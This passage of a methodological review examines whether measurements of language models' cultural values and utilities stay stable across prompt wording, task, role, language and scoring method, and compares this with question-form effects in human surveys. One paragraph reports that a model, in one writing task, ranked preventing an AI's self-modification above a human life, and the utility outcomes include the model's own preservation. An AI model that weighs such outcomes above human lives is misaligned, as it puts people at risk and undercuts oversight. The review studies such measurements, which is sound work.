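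They then changed four parts of the procedure. The models either rated the two letters jointly, on a scale from strong preference for one to strong preference for the other, or rated each separately. The scale had four, five or six points. The prompt cast the model as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. The models either gave a rating straight away or explained their reasons first. The table shows the published effect sizes, with "n.s." for changes that are not significant at the 5% level.

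| Dimension | Joint or separate rating | Scale length | Role | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.043 (n.s.) | 0.069 | 0.293 | 0.178 (n.s.) |
| Indulgence | 0.168 | 0.088 | 0.064 (n.s.) | 0.487 |
| Long-term orientation | 0.053 (n.s.) | 0.067 | 0.367 | 0.770 |
| Masculinity | 0.076 | 0.031 (n.s.) | 0.088 (n.s.) | 0.283 |
| Power distance | 0.025 (n.s.) | 0.046 | 0.106 (n.s.) | 0.015 (n.s.) |
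| Uncertainty avoidance | 0.102 | 0.043 | 0.338 | 0.298 (n.s.) |

Fourteen of the 24 effects are significant, when chance would produce about one. Every dimension shifted under at least one change, but power distance shifted only when the scale length changed. Masculinity and indulgence did not shift when the role changed. Joint ratings varied more than separate ratings, which clustered near neutral.

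The effect sizes are harder to trust than the pattern of significance. Those for reasoning and joint rating use the weighted formula described earlier, which can give at most 0.5 on a 0–1 scale when both groups are equally large. The 0.770 for reasoning must therefore come from unequal groups, a different scale or a different calculation. The figures for scale length and role are standard deviations of the group averages, so they can't be compared with those for reasoning and joint rating. The role figure for long-term orientation is 0.367, which would require average ratings such as 0.05, 0.50 and 0.95 with three equally large groups on a 0–1 scale. Either the role almost completely reversed the models' ratings, or the published figures use a different unit.

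A letter that GPT-4o rewrote to sound collectivist may read worse, in which case a model's preference is weak evidence of its values. But poor writing wouldn't by itself explain why a preference changed with the role, since the letters stayed the same.

Khan and colleagues consider the three roles similar enough that they should not change how a letter is judged. This is debatable for long-term orientation, where the role had its largest effect. A hiring manager, unlike an applicant, bears the cost if a new employee leaves after a year. The effect sizes have no sign, so they don't show whether models favoured the long-term letters more in the hiring-manager role.

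### Fitting a scale of preferences

*Utility Engineering* argues the opposite, that large models have coherent preferences behind their individual answers. The team, led by Mantas Mazeika at the Center for AI Safety, collected 500 outcomes ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid striking the Earth. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time, in counterbalanced order, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?", and accepted only A or B.

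From these choices they estimated a utility for each outcome, a number that is higher the more the model prefers it. Their method, a Thurstonian model, treats each utility as varying around an average μ with a spread σ:

P(model picks x over y) = Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 0.5. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0 and both spreads are 1, the fraction is 0.71, and the model should pick the better outcome 76% of the time. If the average utilities differ by 2 instead, this rises to 92%. A computer searches for the values of μ and σ that best reproduce the observed choices.

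A single scale fits badly if the choices contradict each other, for example if a model prefers a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot, and a parrot to a kayak. Random choices would produce a cycle like this in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models did so in fewer than 1% of triples. Their choices were also partly consistent in free text. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

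The researchers also repeated the comparisons with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in seven languages, with typing errors, with other option labels, with the question reworded, and after long passages of software code. The fitted utilities correlated strongly between versions. A strong correlation is easier to get when the outcomes vary this much, because almost any ranking will put the asteroid below the kayak. The correlation over the whole list can stay high even if a model reorders outcomes with similar utilities, and people from different cultures are more likely to disagree about those.

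The fitted utilities also produce the exchange rates between lives that Khan and colleagues challenged by adding a neutral option. For each country, the researchers fitted a curve to the utility of saving N lives:

utility = a × ln(N) + b

If two countries share the same a, the numbers of lives with equal utility satisfy

N₁ / N₂ = e^((b₂ − b₁) / a)

The exponential magnifies small differences. If b differs by 1.15 between two countries, the exchange rate is about three to one when a is 1, but ten to one when a is 0.5. The less a model distinguishes between saving ten people and saving a hundred, the smaller a is and the more extreme the rate. The headline result for GPT-4o, roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, could reflect a modest preference between countries combined with a weak response to the number of lives saved.

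### The same choice in a news article or a vlog

Trhlik and colleagues accept that pairwise choices stay stable when the question is reworded, and test whether they also stay stable when the task changes. They gave five models (two Llama models, Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) the same pairs in five settings. In one setting the model got only the question, and in the others it had to choose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video diary script. The models could reason for up to 768 tokens (a few hundred words) before choosing A or B. The experiments produced over 1.2 million choices.

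One experiment covered 15 countries and six traits. Four traits were matters of taste, such as which country has "better vibes" or a more interesting culture. The other two, democracy and life expectancy, can be checked against published measures. For each model and trait, the researchers tested whether the choices differed between each pair of settings. The choices differed significantly in 37% of the 300 comparisons (40% for matters of taste and 31% for the measurable traits). Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices changed most often (33 of 60 comparisons) and the smallest Llama model's changed least often (15 of 60).

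In controls on Llama-3.3-70B, changing the task produced significant differences in 22 of 60 cells (37%). Paraphrasing the prompt did so in 3 of 30 (10%), and changing the temperature in 8 of 150 (5%), the rate expected by chance at the usual significance threshold. The comparison between task and paraphrase is informative, but it rests on one model and only 30 paraphrase cells.

Because each cell contains thousands of choices, even a small difference can be statistically significant. The researchers therefore also compared the average rank of seven countries in the Global North, such as Switzerland and Japan, with that of eight in the Global South, such as Kenya and Peru. The gap between the two groups can be at most 7.5 positions in either direction. Changing the task moved it by an average of 1.9 positions on the matters of taste, but only 0.4 on the measurable traits. Compared with their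 averages, all five models leaned further towards the South when writing a vlog and further towards the North when given only the question.

For the other experiment, Trhlik and colleagues applied the *Utility Engineering* method to 50 outcomes involving human life, money, animals, world events, the powers of AI systems and the model's own preservation. The rankings of all 50 outcomes stayed broadly the same, with an average correlation of 0.96 between pairs of settings. Within the outcomes about human life, the average was 0.88, and it fell to 0.71 when the researchers took each model's least similar pair of settings. About 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of settings.

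An auditor would want to know about some of these changes. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the vlog and for none in the other three settings.

Exchange rates between outcomes varied more across tasks than the outcomes' ranks did. For each pair of outcomes, Trhlik and colleagues divided one utility by the other in each of the five tasks, then compared the largest result with the smallest. The median difference was 2.47-fold, reported earlier as about 2.5-fold. For the median pair of outcomes, the average difference between two tasks was 1.55-fold.

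These exchange rates are ratios of utilities, not numbers of lives as in *Utility Engineering*, so a small change in the divisor can change the rate a lot when the divisor is near zero. Suppose saving a life has a utility of 2 and a small cash prize has 0.2, so the rate is 10. If the prize's utility drops to 0.1 in another task, the rate doubles to 20, although the model may still rank both outcomes as before. In the average model, the rate changed more than 38-fold for one pair in twenty, and near-zero utilities probably explain much of this. The rate between human life and a large sum of money ($1 million or $100 million) is less exposed to this problem, but it still varied about 1.9-fold.

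Random variation alone would also make the largest of five ratios exceed the smallest. The paraphrase and temperature controls count significant differences, so they don't show how large a ratio to expect from noise. Repeating one task five times and calculating the same ratio would show that.

### Making one option better

A utility scale can fit the choices a researcher has collected and still fail to fit new ones. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) therefore changed the outcomes being compared. If a model prefers a new clinic to a tax cut, it should also prefer a better clinic to the same tax cut.

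They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each. GPT-5.5 checked whether the seven versions really formed a ladder from worst to best, and 100 ladders passed. Each version then competed against 30 fixed statements, 20 times per statement. For one ladder and one statement, this gives seven win rates, and the model passes if none of them falls as the version improves:

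p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇

The average pass rate over 16 model configurations was 59.5%. When the models compared two versions directly, they picked the better one about 97% of the time, so confusion about the ladders can't explain most of the failures. The table shows the pass rates for the models tested with reasoning both off and on.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
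| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more coherent and that larger size does not. The evidence on reasoning is strong only for the GPT-5.4 family. Reasoning helped two other models little and made GLM-4.5-Hybrid less coherent. The evidence on size is clearer, since GPT-5.4-Mini was more coherent than the full GPT-5.4 with reasoning on or off.

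The test is strict about dips, since a single lost choice out of 20 can turn a pass into a failure. Most failures do seem to be small dips, because a steadily rising curve fits the win rates well on average (R² of 0.93). The test is also lenient about flat curves, which pass. If a model never picks any version of the clinic over averting a nuclear war, its seven win rates are all zero and it passes without having responded to the improvements at all. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate but notably flat curves, so part of its lead may come from passes like these. Counting only the curves that aren't flat would show how large that part is.

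Pass rates also differed by subject, averaging 89% for life and species, 43% for religion and 39% for personal freedom with reasoning on. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements about religion and freedom in their training data. That would be important for cultural values, but the religion figure comes from a single ladder and the personal freedom figure from three.

In the cover-letter experiment, Khan and colleagues found that asking for reasons first changed which letters models favoured on three of the six dimensions. Ajayi and colleagues measured whether a model's choices were consistent with each other, regardless of which values they favoured. A model could become more consistent when it reasons and also express different values than it does in quick answers. An audit with reasoning off may then report values that differ from those users see with reasoning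 on.

### Stated values and chosen actions

Psychologists have long known that people do not always act on the values they state. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) looked for a similar gap in seven language models. They combined 12 countries with 11 topics to create situations, such as work in India or religion in the United States, and tested 56 values from Schwartz's theory in each. A model rated how far it agreed with each value and, separately, chose between two written actions, one expressing the value and one rejecting it. The researchers averaged the responses to eight versions of each prompt.

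They report agreement as an F1 score, which ranges from 0.179 for GPT-3.5 to 0.564 for GPT-4o-mini, and describe the gap as substantial. Their own counts look much better, with only 14% to 19% of the pairs mismatched. The two results are compatible because the F1 score ignores every case in which the model accepted the value both times. As they set it up,

F1 = 2R / (2R + M)

where R is the number of pairs in which the model rejected the value in both its statement and its action, and M is the number of mismatches. GPT-4o-mini had 1,144 mismatches in 7,392 pairs, and its F1 score implies that R was roughly 740. The remaining 5,500 or so pairs, in which it accepted the value twice, count for nothing. If a model rejected a quarter of the values in each task and the two answers were unrelated, 37.5% of the pairs would mismatch. By that standard, stated values do predict the chosen actions, though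 far from perfectly.

The mismatches often went mostly in one direction. In 1,385 of GPT-3.5's 1,421 mismatches, the model rejected a value and then chose the action expressing it. Claude Sonnet 4 did the reverse in 903 of its 1,106 mismatches. This pattern may come from how the actions are written. In one example, a model rejected "social power" at work in India but chose an action in which a manager makes decisions for the team, delegates well and enforces deadlines. Someone can dislike domination and still approve of that manager. Shen and colleagues' annotators judged 88% of a sample of the actions correct, so the descriptions are not arbitrary, but choosing between two of them is still closer to answering a survey than to running a team.

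In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) had models play characters from J.R.R. Tolkien's novels. As each character, a model filled in the Portrait Values Questionnaire and decided how many of ten coins to give a beggar. In the more stable models, characters who scored higher on benevolence or universalism tended to give more, and those who scored higher on power or achievement tended to give less. However, these correlations were weak, at below 0.3 even for Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, the most stable model.

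The correlation between questionnaire answers and donations is weak partly because both measures are unstable. Before each test, the model had a short conversation about an unrelated topic, such as chess or grammar. When the topic changed, the characters' order on Mixtral's questionnaire correlated with their previous order at only 0.43, and their order by donations at only 0.31. Measures this unstable are unlikely to correlate much above √(0.43 × 0.31), or about 0.37. This limit is a rough guide, since the researchers compared questionnaires and donations that followed the same topic. The result is stronger evidence that these models played their characters inconsistently than that they say one thing and do another. It also concerns assigned characters, not the values a model expresses by default.

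### When a different answer is the right one

A teacher can have stable values and still stress obedience to six-year-olds crossing a road and independence to school-leavers, because the same concern for her pupils calls for different things. Kovač and colleagues similarly distinguish between changes in a model that a user wants, such as those that follow from an instruction to play a character, and changes that come from an irrelevant topic of conversation.

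One way to tell justified shifts from defects is to ask whether the new setting contains a reason for the new answer. A conversation about chess gives no reason to value tradition more. When no character was assigned, Mixtral's ranking of its ten values stayed mostly the same after such a change (a correlation of 0.84), while Llama-2-70B-chat's changed much more (0.47). Life expectancy in Peru does not depend on whether someone is writing an essay or a vlog, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers on life expectancy differed significantly between six of the ten pairs of tasks. Those shifts are defects, and so are shifts in the relative worth of a life in two regions, unless the task itself supplies a relevant difference.

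Matters of taste are less clear. A vlog script is in the first person, and the user will read it aloud as their own opinion, so the model has to predict what that user would say. It can do this without any change in its own preferences, as a ghostwriter can. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a changed preference from a changed prediction of what the user expects. A follow-up study could keep the writing task but tell the model that the user wants its best judgment and will act on it. If the differences between tasks disappeared, writing conventions would explain them; otherwise, the task would be changing the advice itself.

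It may be acceptable for a model to change its emphasis depending on who asks, but not its recommendation. Suppose a grown daughter wants to move to another city, and both she and her parents ask a model for advice. The model can reasonably talk to the parents about staying close to her and to the daughter about how to break the news. But if, given the same facts, it tells the parents that she ought to stay and the daughter that she ought to go, at least one of them has received bad advice. An auditor could test for this by keeping the facts fixed, changing who asks, and scoring the recommendation separately from the emphasis.

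Ajayi and colleagues argue that people can trust an agent only if its choices in one situation help to predict its choices in another. An agent can meet this condition and still be sensitive to context, as long as its choices change regularly enough for people to learn the pattern. The shift of all five models towards the Global South in vlogs is regular enough, whether or not it is justified. An auditor who used only the bare question, as most researchers do to elicit values, would miss this shift. In the experiment on utilities, the bare question was also not typical of the five settings, since its rankings differed more from the others than those of any setting except the Reddit post.

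## What stays the same when the form changes

Reversing the response scale or changing the task in a cultural questionnaire may shift every model's score by the same amount. The scores would then be unreliable, but the models would stay in the same order, just as a bathroom scale that reads three kilos too heavy still shows which of two people weighs more.

Some earlier results suggested that models' answers are fairly stable. Chandak and colleagues found that paraphrasing changed fewer than 9% of the recommendations they collected from recent models. Trhlik and colleagues found that models ranked 50 outcomes in broadly the same order across tasks.

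### Measuring agreement between rankings

Kendall's W summarises how well several rankings agree, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). If m formats each rank n models, and no models tie,

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Each model's ranks over all the formats add up to a total, and S is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. In this invented example, three models get a score for how secular their answers are.

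| Model | Original scale | Reversed scale | Free text | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 (1st) | 0.60 (1st) | 0.62 (2nd) | 4 |
| B | 0.70 (2nd) | 0.50 (2nd) | 0.66 (1st) | 5 |
| C | 0.60 (3rd) | 0.40 (3rd) | 0.45 (3rd) | 9 |

The average total is 6, so S = (−2)² + (−1)² + 3² = 14 and W = (12 × 14) / (9 × 24) ≈ 0.78. W is 1 for the first two formats alone, even though reversing the scale lowered every score by 0.20.

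Random rankings give an average W of 1/m, where m is the number of formats, or 0.33 for three formats and 0.50 for two. With only three models and three formats, random rankings give a W of 0.78 or more 19% of the time, so a W that high would be weak evidence of a stable order.

### Twenty models in four roles

Didenko and colleagues built GYROval to test whether the ranking of models stays the same when the form changes. It has 224 short scenarios, each with two legitimate courses of action. The scenarios measure values on two axes, one from sacred to secular and the other from obedience to emancipation (autonomy, choice, equality and a say in decisions). A model's score on each axis is the share of its choices on the secular or emancipative side. The scenarios cover seven themes and place the model in four roles: advising a user, acting as an agent, choosing on someone's behalf or judging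 someone's behaviour.

The order of the models changed less than their scores, which depended heavily on the role the model was given. Averaged over 20 models, the score was 0.573 when the model acted as an agent and 0.797 when it judged someone else, a difference of more than 20% of the scale. Scores varied almost as much by theme, from 0.549 for science to 0.756 for family.

| What changed | Models | W expected by chance | W, emancipative axis | W, secular axis |
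|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role (4) | 20 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Theme (7) | 20 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Language (2) | 11 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Temperature (2) | 11 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Every value is above what 95% of random rankings reach. That is a low bar, though. Converting W to the average correlation between pairs of rankings makes the results easier to judge:

average correlation = (mW − 1) / (m − 1)

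The correlation across roles is only 0.35 on the secular axis, compared with 0.65 on the emancipative axis. Even if the models were perfectly stable, the correlation would not reach 1, because each role has its own scenarios. Didenko and colleagues estimated that the highest correlation this design allows is 0.56 on the secular axis and 0.80 on the emancipative axis. Both observed correlations are lower, so roles reorder the models more than the different scenarios alone would.

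The ranking changes mostly in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both axes, while T-lite, a Russian model, ranged from 4th to 19th on the emancipative axis. An auditor can rely on the order of two models at opposite ends of the ranking but not on the difference between 8th and 11th place.

Whether such a W counts as stable also depends on what it is compared with. Trhlik and colleagues, who studied emotions and personality traits in models' free text across tasks, found an average W of 0.66. They compared it with perfect agreement and concluded that the rankings depended on context. Didenko and colleagues found a W of 0.69 across roles, with both axes combined, but compared it with chance and concluded that the order held. The models in GYROval were also much further apart, so they were less likely to swap places.

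GYROval's design could make the ranking of models look more stable than it is. The options always appeared in the same order, and the secular or emancipative one came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where a keyword check could identify it. A model that tends to pick the second option would score higher in every role, theme and language, which would keep its rank steady whatever its values. Didenko and colleagues found no substantial effect of option order in a pilot, but the records don't give the number of scenarios, the models used or the size of any effect. They also used only one prompt template, so GYROval doesn't show that the ranking stays the same with paraphrased prompts or free-text answers.

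### The Russian version

Eleven of the models, most of them developed in Russia, also answered a Russian translation of the same scenarios. On the emancipative axis, ten of the 11 scored higher in Russian, but the average shift, ignoring direction, was only 0.029. On the secular axis it was 0.036. Random variation between runs moved scores by at most 0.0013, too little to explain these shifts. But when Didenko and colleagues treated each scenario as one observation, no model's shift remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. The models clearly answered differently in Russian on these scenarios, but they might not on a new set. The averages could also be small because changes in individual answers cancelled out.

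The same group had found much larger language effects in 2025, when they tested six models in five languages with short questions based on Hofstede's dimensions. One model's answers often varied more across languages than different models' answers did within one language. Didenko and colleagues attribute the smaller effects in the new study mainly to its scenarios, which describe a concrete situation instead of asking for an attitude. That is plausible, but the theory of culture, the models and the languages also changed between the two studies. Asking the new models the old questions in English and Russian would show how much the scenarios contributed.

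### A stable order and a changing match

A reliable ranking of models still doesn't show which community a model matches. Suppose people in some country average 0.58 on the scale in the invented example. On the original scale, Model C is closest to that average, at 0.60, and Model A is furthest from it. On the reversed scale, Model A is closest, at 0.60, and Model C is furthest. The three models rank in the same order in both formats, but a ministry looking for the best match would choose a different model in each.

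GYROval can't settle such a question because no humans have answered its scenarios. Didenko and colleagues don't place models on a country map because the models' scores and the countries' coordinates are in different units.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested 12 models with ten survey questions to place them on the Inglehart-Welzel map. All ten models that answered enough questions landed in the self-expression half when the prompt had a neutral tone, but their exact positions were not stable across tones. Making the prompt friendly or combative moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 map units, comparable to the distance between countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by no more than 0.11.

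For each model and question, they calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (spread over repeated runs + spread over prompts) / spread between models

where each spread is a standard deviation. The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of 117 pairs of model and question. GPT-4o exceeded it on six of the ten questions, so unreliable answers are not confined to small models.

The cut-off of 1 is somewhat arbitrary. Adding two standard deviations overstates the combined noise if the two sources are independent. If each is 0.6 times the spread between models, their sum gives a ratio of 1.2, while the usual formula for independent errors, √(0.6² + 0.6²), gives 0.85. Nguyen and Ahmad chose the sum as a cautious upper bound. The ratio also depends on which other models are in the study, because adding one with unusual answers widens the spread between models and makes the others look more reliable. Finally, the ratio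 describes a single answer, and averaging over 30 independent wordings would cut the wording noise by a factor of √30, or about 5.5.

Broad patterns also held across changes of wording in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), where four models estimated how acceptable people in 90 societies find various behaviours. With all three prompts, every model's estimates differed less between societies than people's answers did, although the exact figures changed with the prompt. This result concerns what models know about other societies, not their default stance.

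### How the procedure changes the closest match

Most alignment studies report how close a model is to a population. Libovický compared this closeness across four procedures. Each model gave just a number or reasoned first, using greedy decoding or repeated sampling. The table shows the mean squared difference between the models and Americans, so lower figures mean a closer match.

| Model | Number only, greedy | Number only, sampled | Reasoning first, greedy | Reasoning first, sampled |
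|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.059 |
| Mistral | 0.094 | 0.041 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| EuroLLM | 0.165 | 0.059 | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.199 | 0.062 |

The model closest to Americans is Qwen, Mistral or Llama, depending on the procedure. Across the four columns, the ranks add up to 7 for Mistral, 9 for Llama, and 12 each for EuroLLM and Qwen. This gives a Kendall's W of 0.225, slightly below the 0.25 expected by chance. The ranking therefore shows no stability in this test, although four small models are too few for a firm conclusion.

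Sampling gave a closer match than greedy decoding in all eight comparisons. This may be partly because a population's average usually lies between the answer options, as does the average of many sampled answers, while greedy decoding gives a single answer per question, such as 0.67 or 1. Random answers would have the same advantage, since a model that picked at random would average 0.5 on every question. If people's averages were typically 0.2 away from that midpoint, the random model's mean squared difference would be 0.04, better than 15 of the 16 results in the table. Studies that use this measure should therefore report the score of random answers for comparison.

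### Three measures of closeness

The mean squared difference compares only averages. Suppose half of a population calls religion very important and the other half calls it not at all important, while a model gives each of the two middle answers half the time. Both average 0.5, so the difference is zero, even though the model never gives the same answer as anyone in the population.

Libovický's second measure, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, would detect this. It compares the shares p and q of two groups that give each answer:

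KL divergence = sum over all answers of p × ln(p / q)

KL divergence, like the Jensen-Shannon distance, grows as the two distributions diverge. KL divergence and the mean squared difference can move in opposite directions. When Llama 3 gave only numbers, switching from greedy decoding to sampling improved its mean squared difference from 0.098 to 0.073 but worsened its KL divergence from 1.71 to 2.99. Across all languages and countries, the correlation between the two measures was only 0.28 for Llama 3, compared with 0.83 for Mistral.

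Neither measure captures how answers to different questions correlate. For example, someone who wants religion to have a larger role in society is also more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický's third measure, the self-correlation distance, captures how much these correlations differ between a country and a model. It correlates the answers to every pair of questions, across people for the country and across repeated conversations for the model.

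Mistral had the closest averages in the table when it reasoned first and Libovický sampled its answers, but its self-correlation distance from Americans was 1.62, while the countries he compared were only 0.64 to 0.95 apart. Its answers were correlated with each other much more strongly than people's are, possibly because each model answered the whole questionnaire in one conversation that included its earlier answers. People also remember their earlier answers, but less exactly.

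The right measure depends on what the model is used for. Someone simulating individual voters needs answers to different questions to correlate as they do among real voters. A ministry that wants a model's advice to fit its citizens' views may care mostly about the average answer on questions where citizens largely agree, and about the full distribution of answers where they are divided.

### Clear cases and close calls

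A model can also look stable because the questions are easy. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compares clear and ambiguous moral choices, using a set of scenarios called MoralChoice. According to the summary by Didenko and colleagues, it has 687 scenarios in which one action is clearly preferable and 680 in which neither is. All three human annotators agreed that 90% of the clear cases were clear-cut. The researchers put the scenarios to 28 models in six forms, combining three question templates with two orders of the actions. Models mostly answered the clear cases consistently but were much less consistent on the ambiguous ones.

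Cultural values mostly concern questions on which people disagree. Almost every society disapproves of robbing a neighbour, so a test made up of such questions would make a model look stable without revealing anything about its culture. How far a grown daughter should defer to her parents is a better question because people disagree about it, but a model's answer may also depend more on the wording.

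A model can lean firmly one way on a question that people dispute. In Huang's test, phrasing changed verdicts only on close calls, so a researcher can expect stable answers to such a question.

The effect of wording also depends on the type of task. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) tested five wordings of each task and measured how much the scores varied relative to their average. Scores on the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire varied by 9.3%, while scores for decisions in concrete scenarios varied by only 2.5%. This supports the view of Didenko and colleagues that scenarios are steadier than questions about attitudes. But the questionnaire has only about four items for each value, so one changed answer moves a score noticeably. If the scenario scores average over many more decisions, they would vary less for that reason alone.

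### Where the variation comes from

Researchers need to know how much each source contributes to the variation in scores to decide what to test more of. *Brittlebench* (2026) splits the variation in models' accuracy into three parts: stable differences between questions, differences between wordings of the same question, and differences between runs of the same prompt. Comparing several models adds a fourth part, the differences between models.

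Didenko and colleagues haven't published such a split for GYROval, but they give scores for each model in each role. These figures are a rough split from a standard two-way analysis of those 80 scores.

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Role | 0.0090 | 50% |
| Model | 0.0051 | 29% |
| Combination of model and role | 0.0038 | 21% |

This split of the variance explains why scores change with the role while the models' order mostly stays the same. A model's score in a single role typically differs from its average over roles by √(0.0090 + 0.0038), or about 0.11. When two models play the same role, the role's general effect cancels out, leaving only the effects specific to each combination of model and role. The error in the gap between the two models is √(2 × 0.0038), or about 0.09, while the typical gap is √(2 × 0.0051), or about 0.10. Models therefore keep their order when they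 are far apart but often swap when they are close together.

These shares are approximate. There are only four roles, and each has its own scenarios, so the share attributed to role includes differences between scenarios. The scores also count how often a model chose the second option, which is usually but not always the secular or emancipative one.

Repeated runs add almost nothing here. Most models were sampled 30 times on every scenario at temperature zero, which gives 6,750 answers, but the median correlation between runs of the same scenario was 0.985. The standard correction divides the number of answers by

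1 + (runs per scenario − 1) × correlation between runs

which is about 29.6. The 6,750 answers therefore carry about as much information as 228 independent ones, roughly one per scenario.

### Why new wordings reduce error more than repeats

Suppose a researcher can afford to run a questionnaire a fixed number of times. With V wordings and R repeats of each, the variance of the average score is

variance = (variance between wordings) / V + (variance between repeats) / (V × R)

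Adding wordings shrinks both terms, but adding repeats shrinks only the second. Because the total, V × R, is fixed, the second term is the same however the researcher divides that total between wordings and repeats, so using more wordings is never worse.

For example, suppose the variance between wordings and the variance between repeats are both 0.010, and the budget is 12 runs. Running one wording 12 times gives an error variance of 0.010 + 0.010/12, or a typical error of 0.10. Running 12 wordings once each gives 0.020/12, or a typical error of 0.04. Assuming equal variances favors repeating, because at temperature zero a repeated prompt would usually produce the same answer every time.

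Didenko and colleagues cite a calculation by Žatuchin in which increasing the number of repeats from one to 20 raised a measure of reliability only from 0.347 to 0.365. Perfect agreement between repeats can also be meaningless. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a model that graded 20 texts twice and gave each the same score both times. Its reliability was 1.000, but identical scores would have produced that result even if the grading was bad.

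Adding new questions can reduce error even more than adding new wordings. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) split the error in models' average scores on the MMLU knowledge test into its sources. Differences between questions contributed about 80% of the error, and wording only 2.7%. The best plan was to add questions first, then wordings once the questions ran out. For the same budget, asking every question three times in one wording gave an error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as the best plan did.

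Collecting more data with one wording can make a result more misleading. Messing simulated studies that used a single model and prompt to judge thousands of pairs of chatbot replies. With 2,000 pairs, the studies' 95% confidence intervals contained the right figure only 78% of the time, instead of 95%. Adding pairs narrowed the intervals but did not reduce the error from using one model and prompt, so the intervals stayed centred on a slightly wrong figure.

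The share of variance that language explains depends on what else varies, so a small share doesn't always mean a small effect. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) found that language explained less than 0.2% of the variance in moral ratings across nine languages. In this case the effect was also small, a typical shift of about 0.04 standard deviations. But if the cases had ranged from jaywalking to murder, even a sizeable language effect would have explained only a small share of the variance.

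Averaging across wordings also can't remove an error they all share. If 12 wordings all list the traditional answer first, position bias affects them all alike, so the researcher has to vary the order of the answers too.

The wordings must also measure the same thing, so Messing kept the answer format constant. He left out a fifth MMLU prompt because it didn't ask for a letter, and many replies were cut off before the answer. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%. Scores can be averaged across paraphrases and option orders, but forced-choice and free-text answers can also measure different things, so each answer format needs its own score.

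## How people's survey answers shift

People also change their answers when a researcher rewords a question or adds an option. If their answers shift as much as language models' answers do, the instability is a problem for surveys in general rather than a reason to distrust models' scores in particular. Survey researchers have measured these effects in people for decades, so their size can be compared with that of the effects in models.

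### Experiments on question form

In a split-ballot experiment, researchers give two comparable samples different forms of the same question, so any large difference between their answers should come from the form. *Experiments in Question Wording, Form, and Context in Attitude Surveys, 1971-1980* (Schuman and Presser, 2006) contains the data from over 200 experiments in 34 American surveys. The table shows results from a review, *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982), and, for the question about politics, from *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments* (Schuman and Scott, 1988).

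| Change of form | Effect on people's answers |
|---|---|
| Reversing a statement about the causes of crime | 59.6% blamed individuals when that meant agreeing, 43.2% when it meant disagreeing |
| Replacing "agree or disagree" with a choice between views | The share calling men better suited to politics fell from 47.0% to 33.1% |
| Offering a middle option | 10 to 20 points more neutral answers in one series of experiments, 15 to 49 in another |
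| Changing the order of answers read aloud | About 2 points more for the answer read first |
| Asking about young drivers before drivers in general | The share saying that general driving standards had dropped fell from 34% to 27% |
| Letting people answer in their own words | The share wanting a sense of accomplishment (or its nearest equivalent) most from a job fell from 59.1% to 21.3% |

These effects are large, except for the effect of answer order. Changing the politics question moves the average by 0.139 on a 0–1 scale, more than the standard deviation of 0.114 between countries in Khan and colleagues' data. Part of that shift may be legitimate, since the second form also added the answer that men and women are equally suited.

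When researchers repeated the experiment in 1982, the gap between the two forms was 13.3 points, nearly the same as the 13.9 points in 1974. The share calling men better suited had fallen by about nine points on both forms, so either one would have shown the same trend. Survey researchers often compare groups or years using one fixed form, assuming that its effect cancels out.

Question format can change the size of the gap between groups. In 1982, the least and most educated respondents were 30 points apart on the agree-or-disagree form but only 13 points apart on the other.

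### Why people's answers change

The political scientist Philip Converse argued in the 1960s that many people have no real opinion on the issues pollsters ask about. When people were interviewed several times over four years, many changed their answers on some issues seemingly at random. Such answers became known as non-attitudes. Kalton and Schuman describe an example in which 30% of respondents gave opinions on proposed laws that few, if any, could have heard of. The share fell to 10% or less when the question offered a "no opinion" option.

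John Zaller, in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), argued that people hold many conflicting considerations and answer survey questions based on whichever come to mind. A father may want his grown daughter to live nearby and also want her to be independent. His answer could depend on whether the previous question was about loneliness or careers.

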